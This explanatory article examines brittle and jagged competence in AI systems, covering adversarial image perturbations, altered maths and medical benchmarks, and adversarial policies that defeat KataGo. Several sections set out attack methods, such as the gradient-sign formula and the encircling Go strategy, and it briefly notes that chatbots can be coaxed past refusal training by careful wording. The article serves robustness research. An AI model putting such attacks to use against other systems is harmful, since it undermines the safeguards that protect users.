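# Brittle and narrow competence in AI systems that outperform humans at analysis

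## What is brittle or narrow competence?

On 21 November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified a proof of this 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, using Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had found the proof with the help of the company's model Claude. Three days later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) introduced a test on which leading AI models from several companies, including Anthropic, sometimes fail elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

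Brittle or narrow competence is the ability to perform well on one range of inputs or tasks but not on others that a person of the same skill could handle. Researchers have found it in game programs, image classifiers, chatbots and agents (AI models that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task). An employer who watches an applicant solve hard problems can usually assume that the applicant can solve easy ones too, but that assumption often fails with AI systems.

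The proof and the mug question are not directly comparable. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered its search, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Lean checks every deduction by rule, so a bad step would not have got through. The mug question allows one answer and has no checker. Kelly and colleagues also built their test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the two examples don't show how often an ordinary user would run into such a failure. The proof, however, came at the end of a run of hundreds of long-open problems solved with AI assistance since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

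### Brittle, narrow and jagged

A system is brittle if its performance drops sharply after a change in the input or setting that a competent person would handle easily. It is narrow if it is strong on one kind of task but lacks the related abilities that an equally skilled person would have. It is jagged if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks differs markedly from the human pattern. Many systems are all three, which is probably why people use the words interchangeably, but a system can be any one without the others.

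Suppose a shipping company tests a program called Reader, which reads customs forms as accurately as the company's best clerk, whether the page is crisp, crumpled or photographed at an angle. It has trouble with the same forms that clerks do. Reader's competence is narrow because it cannot make sense of a customer's letter about a form, which any clerk that good could do.

A program called Clerk handles forms, letters and invoices, each about as well as an ordinary employee, and it does worst on the tasks that employees do worst. But Clerk is brittle, because when the company moves the date box from the left of the form to the right, the share of forms it reads correctly drops from 98% to 40%.

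A program called Counsel drafts opinions on customs law, translates contracts and plans delivery routes better than the company's specialists, and changes in layout or wording don't make it worse. But it is always worse than a trainee at counting the boxes in a photograph, whatever the format. Its competence is jagged rather than narrow or brittle, because it does many tasks well and its weakness is consistent.

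Whether a system is jagged depends on the list of tasks used to judge it. Reader's performance varies across types of customs form in the same way a clerk's does, so it is not jagged on that list, but it is jagged if the list also includes letters. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), who propose a single-number index of jaggedness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore begin by asking what the list should contain. It could contain cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the jobs that people give to deployed models. Each choice has drawbacks. A list of cognitive abilities is short and stable, but a high score on it may not carry over to real work. A list of practical skills is easier for users to interpret, but it can run to thousands of entries.

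### Average cases and worst cases

Average-case performance is how well a system does on average over typical inputs. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst, including any that someone has chosen to make it fail. A system can have good average-case performance and still do terribly in the worst case.

Say the shipping company processes 10,000 forms in a month and its software gets 9,900 right, which is 99%. All 100 errors fall on forms from one port, and that port sent exactly 100 forms. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on each kind of input, weighted by how common that kind is:

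0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%

The software is wrong about every form from one port, but its overall accuracy doesn't show this. If trade shifts and that port comes to supply a fifth of all forms, accuracy falls to 80%, even though the software hasn't changed. If a smuggler notices the fault and sends everything through that port, accuracy on the smuggler's forms is zero.

Now compare software whose 1% of errors fall at random, on any form from any port. Its average is the same 99%, but here a second attempt usually puts the error right. To tell these situations apart, researchers run a system several times on the same task. Pass@1 is the chance of success on one attempt, pass@k the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k the chance of success on all k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

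pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k

With *p* = 0.99 and four attempts, pass@4 is almost 100% and pass^4 is about 96%. For the software that always fails on the one port, both figures stay at 99%, because repeating a test never changes its result. A wide gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore suggests inconsistency, and a low pass@k suggests there is something the system cannot do at all.

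The relevant measure depends on the job. A proof search needs only one success, provided that a checker can recognise it, so pass@k is the relevant figure. A customs desk has to get every form right, so consistency matters more. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and closely related versions of a question.

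Worst-case performance is much harder to measure than average performance. A random sample of inputs gives a fair estimate of the average, but it can miss the inputs on which the system does worst. A tester can therefore report only the worst result found so far, and the true worst case may be lower.

### Three ways to fail on an easy case

Some failures come from missing an implicit constraint, an unstated fact that decides the right answer, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They recommended walking. The question is difficult because it leaves out a fact that any human reader would supply. Users often leave what they want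 unstated in the same way. In November 2026, the commentator thezvi complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user meant it to do. This is one reviewer's impression rather than a measurement, though most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

Other failures appear when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which developers trained the system. Systems often fail on such inputs because they rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the limits of language models, gives an example from 2018, a neural network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy but leaned towards "malignant" whenever the picture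 contained a ruler. Rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training pictures. In a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, or none, the cue does not help distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones. Testing the network on more pictures from the original source would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there.

The remaining possibility is an adversarial input, which a person or another program has deliberately chosen to make a system fail. The same essay mentions chatbots that users can still coax into complying with dangerous requests by careful wording, despite extensive training to refuse. Average performance is of very little use to a defender here, because an attacker who finds one wording that works can keep using it.

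The same weakness can surface in more than one of these ways. The clinic without rulers runs into the shortcut by accident, while a fraudster who puts a ruler beside a harmless mole to support an insurance claim would be exploiting it. The remedies therefore differ. Better sampling of everyday questions can expose missed facts, and data from new sites can expose shortcuts, but finding an adversarial input usually requires someone to search for one.

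### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

People noticed long before chatbots that some tasks humans find easy are hard for computers, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988; passage reproduced on the website 4o4 AI) that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox, which Erdil (2024) illustrates with two tasks in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people on tasks like the cats until the 2010s.

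Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has tested it empirically and that it reflects which problems AI researchers consider worth working on. He also denies that it can predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI. He has a point about the evidence, because a proper test would need a sample of tasks chosen without regard to how well machines do them. It would also have to count the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, which don't get cited as paradoxes.

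Recent robotics results only partly fit Moravec's expectations. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got full marks for playing a toy piano. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed a total of five dishes. Moravec would have expected these results. But all nine models also got full marks for walking the robot around packages in a warehouse, with a separate controller to keep it balanced, and he thought getting about was one of the hardest skills.

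Erdil also makes the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. This is easier to defend than the claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa, and it is enough to support the idea of jaggedness.

The word "jagged" came into use with language models. In September 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors posted a paper on an experiment with consultants, in which they described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily while others that look about as difficult are beyond it. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage, for models that solve complex mathematics problems but get the answer wrong when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a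 note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. The phrases differ slightly, because the 2023 paper was about tasks of similar apparent difficulty, whereas Karpathy was struck by failures on problems far easier than the ones the models could solve.

### People are uneven too

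No person is equally good at everything, and a brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at reading maps. Morris and colleagues therefore define "jagged" relative to people, so that uneven ability alone doesn't make a system jagged. They compare a model with the combined performance of a group of people and call it smooth if its strengths and weaknesses fall on the same tasks as the group's. A model that is better or worse than people by the same margin at everything is also smooth.

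People's abilities, unlike those of AI systems, tend to go together. Karpathy wrote, in a post that Metz quotes, that much of human knowledge and problem-solving ability is highly correlated and improves together from birth to adulthood. A difficult exam can therefore stand in for many easier questions. Without that correlation, a tester has to check the easy questions separately.

### What "outperforms humans" can mean

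A human baseline is the measured human performance that testers compare a system against. The baseline may come from average adults or from experts, and the choice can determine the result. In some fields, testers compare systems with other methods instead of people. For example, a new weather model that "beats" the competition has normally outperformed an older forecasting method.

An essay in The Yale Review collects a range of claims about how AI compares with humans. *Nature* reported that AI systems nearly match or exceed human performance in tasks that include reading comprehension and image classification. OpenAI reported that the leading models of the day were approaching the quality of industry experts' work on certain economically valuable tasks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors. These claims concern different people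 doing different work. The essay objects that they all rest on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items, rather than on extended assessment in real settings.

Even a single comparison can mix different human baselines. To illustrate their method, Morris and colleagues place Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Only the mathematics average is for experts, so the model's mathematics score would presumably be even further above the average for ordinary adults.

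The conditions under which the machine is tested matter just as much. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, often do better with more test-time reasoning, which is the computation a model spends working through a problem before it answers. Agents also depend on a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra had to make robotic arms stand three bottles upright. The same model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with new controls that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once. The human baseline likewise depends on whether the person has a calculator or a search engine.

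Test results are also better evidence of competence when the questions are new to the system. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The Yale Review takes this as a strong indication that the earlier problems were in its training data. Exams for people are designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet, so a bar exam result may be better evidence of a law graduate's competence than of a language model's.

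## Does a correct answer survive a small change to the input?

Researchers often alter existing test questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as changing a name in a word problem or the shade of some pixels, and check whether the system still answers correctly. A system that has learned the task should do about as well as before, while one that has memorised the original questions or relies on a shortcut may do much worse.

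Some alterations also make a question harder for people. Suppose doctors fall from 90% to 75% on a set of altered questions and a model falls from 90% to 60%. A 15-point drop would be expected from the added difficulty alone, so only the other 15 points of the model's drop suggest brittleness. This comparison requires testing people on the altered questions, which researchers often don't do.

### Pictures that fool a classifier

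Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that very small changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. They took a picture that a network had classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could barely tell them from the originals.

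Random noise reduces accuracy much less than changes chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, but chosen to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero. Testing a classifier on blurry or grainy pictures therefore reveals little about its worst-case performance.

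An attacker may not need access to the target network. When researchers altered digits to fool one small network, a second network misclassified 20.3% of them, though it made no errors on digits altered with a larger amount of random noise. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) later showed that a single faint pattern could make a network misclassify most of the photographs it was added to, and also worked well on other networks. Such a pattern is more practical for an attacker, who can prepare it once and reuse it.

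### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much quicker way to make these pictures. Their method uses the network's loss, a number that is higher the further the network's output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a change would raise the loss and how steeply it would rise. Goodfellow and colleagues ignore the steepness and move every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

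x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

Here x is the original picture as a list of numbers, x′ is the altered picture, and ε is the size of each shift. The sign is +1 for a pixel if raising its value would increase the loss, and −1 if lowering it would.

A simple classifier shows why this works. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, and a certain picture of a cat scores 0.6. An attacker shifts each input by 0.01, downwards if its weight is positive and upwards if its weight is negative. Every shift lowers the score, by 0.001 on average, so the total change is

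1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1

The score drops to −0.4 and the classifier no longer outputs "cat", although no input has changed by more than 0.01. With 100,000 inputs, changes of the same size would move the score by 100.

If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the shifts would cancel out. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1, the score would typically move by about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03, far too little to change the answer. This explains why a classifier can still be right when its input contains heavy random noise, yet fail after a slight change chosen by an attacker.

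Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a simple classifier of this kind that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range from white to black raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits without difficulty.

They argued that large neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because these networks behave almost like simple weighted sums near any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found evidence against it. The route from an original picture to its altered version crossed many boundaries where the network's behaviour changed, and more of them than a route in a random direction did. The attack still works on deep networks, but the arithmetic above, which is exact for the simple classifier, is at best a partial explanation of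 why.

### Defended classifiers, and people

The obvious defence is to add altered pictures to the training data, which is called adversarial training. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, a network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on pictures with random noise made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident when it was wrong, giving its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%.

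Ten years later, the problem was still unsolved even for small pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained what was then the most robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They tested it with a combination of four attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. The classifier got 73.71% of the attacked pictures right, and 93.68% of the unaltered ones. The best undefended classifiers get almost all of the unaltered pictures right, so the defence somewhat reduced accuracy on those.

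More computing power would probably not have closed the gap at a reasonable price. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from many training runs that matching human performance with the methods then available would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. They concluded that further progress would need better training methods and network designs. A more efficient method would make their estimate obsolete.

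They also checked whether people could classify the attacked pictures. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 pictures, out of 10,000, that the network had got wrong. Assuming they would have got all the others right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, which implies that they correctly classified about 64% of the pictures they looked at.

The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had damaged them too badly for the original label to fit. It had obscured the object in some pictures. In others, it had produced something that looked like a different object, and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. A possible explanation is that an attack can sometimes work by adding a faint picture of the wrong object. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), researchers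 averaged the changes they had computed from several networks and found shapes that people could recognise, including a frog.

The objection that the altered pictures are harder for people is partly right, because some of the pictures are invalid, which explains why nobody gets 100%. But removing the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which leaves people 17 points ahead, as before. The invalid pictures therefore don't explain why the network does worse than people.

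The size of this lead is uncertain. Three raters from one research team are not a representative sample, and they may have missed some of the pictures that the network got right. More importantly, the attack targeted the network's weaknesses, not the people's. Pictures chosen to confuse those three people might have lowered their scores further. The comparison shows that people withstand attacks on a network better than the network does, but not that they withstand attacks in general.

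### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

Researchers can test language models in a similar way by changing words and numbers instead of pixels. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways. They kept the new numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic wouldn't become much harder.

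Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. One possible explanation is that some of the original problems were in the training data. The drop was clear for Google's small Gemma 2 9B but negligible for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so even in 2024 not every model was sensitive to new numbers.

Scores also varied from one set of 100 variants to the next. The best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 points apart for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Scores varied less when only the names changed, but Mirzadeh and colleagues call even that variation striking, and they write that one wouldn't expect it from a pupil who understood the mathematics. Yet chance alone could produce gaps as large as 15 points. A pupil with an 80% chance of getting each problem right would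 have scores on sets of 100 with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Over 50 sets, the pupil's best score would typically be about 18 points above the worst. The variation in the models' scores is thus compatible with an ordinary rate of careless mistakes. The lower average on the variants is better evidence of brittleness, because carelessness would affect the original problems just as much.

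The objection about difficulty is much stronger for another of their experiments, which made the problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. In the longest version, the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount. An hour then costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it. Models did worse on the longer problems, but most people would too. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it was important that accuracy fell faster as they added clauses. But they also note that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step, so the faster fall may partly reflect harder clauses.

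Their best-known test adds a remark that makes no difference to the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The small ones still count, so the answer is

44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's much weaker Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. o1-mini was one of the first models OpenAI trained to reason before answering. It did the rest of the calculation correctly but treated the remark about the kiwis' size as an instruction to subtract them.

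Remarks like this lowered accuracy for every model in the study, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and considerably even for o1-preview, a stronger relative of o1-mini. Showing a model eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem usually didn't help, even though each solution showed the required steps. Some weaker models did improve a lot, but the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

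An irrelevant number would probably mislead some schoolchildren too, since textbook problems rarely contain one and pupils may learn to use every number they are given. The study compared models with an expectation of what a pupil would do, not with pupils' actual scores. Still, an adult who can do the sum would rarely leave the small kiwis out of the count, so I would expect a human drop to be far below 65%.

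The kiwi result shows that a high score on the original problems didn't guarantee success on problems with the same solution and one added remark. It doesn't establish that the tested models match patterns from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest. A model could misinterpret the question and still reason correctly from that interpretation, as o1-mini's otherwise sound arithmetic suggests.

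An essay in The Yale Review argues that such failures have persisted as models have improved, and cites the kiwi problem. That experiment tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show whether 2026 models still fail this way. The drop to 85.8% that Kelly and colleagues found in 2026 is more recent, but it combines the effect of changing a question with the effect of asking it again.

### "None of the other answers"

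Researchers have run similar tests on medical exams, because companies and journalists often cite high exam scores as a sign that a model is ready for the clinic. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the right option, such as "reassurance", with "none of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct in each question, which left 68 questions.

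All six models did worse on the altered questions, even though the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. The two models trained for test-time reasoning dropped the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 (8.8 percentage points), and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 65 to 54 (16.2 points). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 38, ending at 43%.

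Even a model that truly works through a medical problem could score lower on the altered version, although Bedi and colleagues reasoned that it should score the same because the medicine hasn't changed. A candidate who recognises "reassurance" as the right answer to the original question can simply choose it, but the altered question requires the candidate to reject every other option. Someone with a 95% chance of correctly rejecting each of three wrong options has an 86% chance of rejecting all three. A drop as small as DeepSeek-R1's could come from this extra difficulty alone.

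The larger drops are harder to explain this way. DeepSeek-R1 and one of the other models each got 63 of the original questions right, but on the altered questions DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and the other model only 40. Both faced the same change, so the change alone can't explain the difference between them. No doctors or students took the altered test, so nobody knows how much of each drop is due to difficulty. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

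### Medical questions without their pictures

Another way to test understanding is to remove essential information from a question and see whether the score falls as far as it should. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this with questions that pair a short case description with a medical image, such as a scan or photograph. They used 743 questions from a benchmark based on the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from one based on the journal *JAMA*. Clinicians picked out 175 of the NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20% on these 175 questions.

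| Model | NEJM: with image / without | JAMA: with image / without | 175 image-dependent questions: with image / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

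Removing the images lowers scores on JAMA only slightly, mostly because of the questions themselves. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmark rated it as largely solvable from the text, so a good doctor might also do well without the images. A high score is evidence of medical knowledge but not of an ability to read scans.

The results on the 175 selected questions are more worrying. Four of the five models scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, even without the image that the questions supposedly needed. They may have memorised published questions, learned which diagnoses are common, or picked up hints from the answer options. To test for hints, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant answers from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, so the original wrong options had been helping it find the right one.

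GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer when the image was missing, and the scoring counts a refusal as an error. Refusing is arguably the best behaviour in the table, since a doctor shouldn't diagnose from an X-ray they haven't seen. The guesses models made without the image show that part of a model's score on these questions can come from something other than reading images. They are not in themselves a sign of poor judgement, because the researchers had told the models to reply only with an answer option, and a student given the same instruction would guess too.

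Shuffling the answer options gave a more reassuring result. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, and no model lost more than four points. The order of the options seems to matter mainly when a model is guessing. But overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others gets the same score.

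In their harshest test, Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o, which started at only 36.7%, gained five points. On the new versions, a model that ignored the images and repeated its old answers would have scored far lower than GPT-5, so GPT-5 was evidently using the images to some extent. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. Doctors' scores on both versions would show whether they were, and by how much.

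Asking models to reason step by step didn't fix these problems. It lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini on a sample of about 100 questions from two benchmarks. When a model misread an image, further reasoning often built on the mistake. This can be consistent with the better results of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the text-only questions, because reasoning can help rule out a written option but can't recover a detail that the model missed in an image.

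Changing how a case is told can also change a model's answer, though not for every kind of judgement. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on medical cases with altered narratives. All four models were equally stable when deciding which problem was more urgent, changing about 5% of their judgements. In another test, the researchers introduced contradictions into 40 cases, and GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in five of them. The other three models kept the correct judgement in those five, so the cases could still be judged correctly.

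## How can an amateur beat a superhuman Go program?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs have been stronger than any human player for years. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that beats KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, but loses to beginners. One of the researchers then learned its method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

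The medical and arithmetic tests did not show how much of a model's drop in performance came from harder questions. Difficulty can hardly explain KataGo's losses in these games, because amateurs can easily avoid the mistakes that led to them.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo's developer, David Wu, trained it on games it played against itself. Training adjusts the move probabilities to match the results of the search, and the win estimates to match who actually won. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to train on.

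The search adds one position at a time to a tree of continuations, and each addition is called a visit. At every branch, it follows the move with the highest value of

V + α · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average win estimate for the positions examined after that move, and P is the probability the network assigned to the move. N is the number of times the search has continued from the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and α is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried.

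Suppose α is 1 and KataGo's favourite move has a V of 0.9. The only move that would save the game has a P of 0.0001 and, until the search tries it, a provisional V of 0.8. The search won't try that move until 0.8 + 0.0001 × √N exceeds about 0.9, which takes roughly a million visits. A long search can therefore miss a saving move if the network wrongly gives it a very low P.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human beyond about 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

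### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

An adversarial policy is a strategy designed to make a particular opponent play badly. Researchers had already found such strategies against simulated robots, but those robots performed worse than people, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. With KataGo, a superhuman Go program, researchers could test whether a highly skilled system has such weaknesses too.

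Wang and colleagues trained their attacker much as Wu had trained KataGo, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. For this it had to run the network on any position, which anyone who can run a copy of the program can do, but it didn't need to see the network's internal settings.

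The attacker's network started out random, so it would have lost every game against a strong opponent and learned little. The researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

### The early pass

The attacker's first successful strategy exploited the rules for ending and scoring a game. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a game ends when both players pass in succession, and every stone still on the board counts. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo could have captured those stones but passed first. The attacker then passed too and won, because areas containing the attacker's stones didn't count as KataGo's territory.

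This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. When it was one move away from losing by about 86 points, its network predicted, on average, that it would win by about 135.

A human player might pass in the same position, since people normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. But KataGo should have handled the computer rules under which it lost. Wu had trained it under those rules as well as others, and the researchers had set it to use them and switched off its features for human-style play.

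The pass trick was a limited weakness. Even an attacker that simulated KataGo's search exactly won only 8% of games when KataGo had 16 visits per move. The researchers then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while a further move could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But in some positions passing is the only good move, so the patched program had to damage its own position instead. Another attacker learned to steer games into those positions.

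### The encircling attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a far more serious weakness. In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as an empty point touches it. The opponent captures the group by filling the last of those points.

The attacker builds a small group in KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save its stones by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates that KataGo has a better than 99% chance of winning. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

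The attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games at 10 million visits. That figure comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

Search helped so little partly because the attacker's traps became deeper. In a sample of games against KataGo with modest search, KataGo's last chance to save itself came on average 6.4 moves before the capture, compared with 8.4 moves in games at 10 million visits. When the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move, it chose a losing move in all five.

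Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. A later, higher estimate of the computing power used to train KataGo lowers that figure to 10%. An earlier version of the attacker, trained for about half as long, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

The attack also worked on programs that the attacker had never played. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the attacker was choosing its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

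People adapt the method better than the attacker does. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS, an online Go server. That program was a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

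### Why it matters that amateurs beat the attacker

The attacker beats KataGo even though it is a weaker player overall. A beginner on the research team beat the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked as a novice. It may have played slightly below its best against people because it used KataGo's network to predict their replies, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

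The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attacker, so no single scale of playing strength can fit all of these results. The attacker is weak at Go in general but beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, just as someone who always plays paper beats an opponent who always plays rock.

Game theorists call the size of such a weakness exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against the player than against a perfect one. If two perfect players swapped colours after each game, each would win half the time. An attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. The true figure may be higher, because nobody can compute the best possible opponent in a game with around 10¹⁷² positions.

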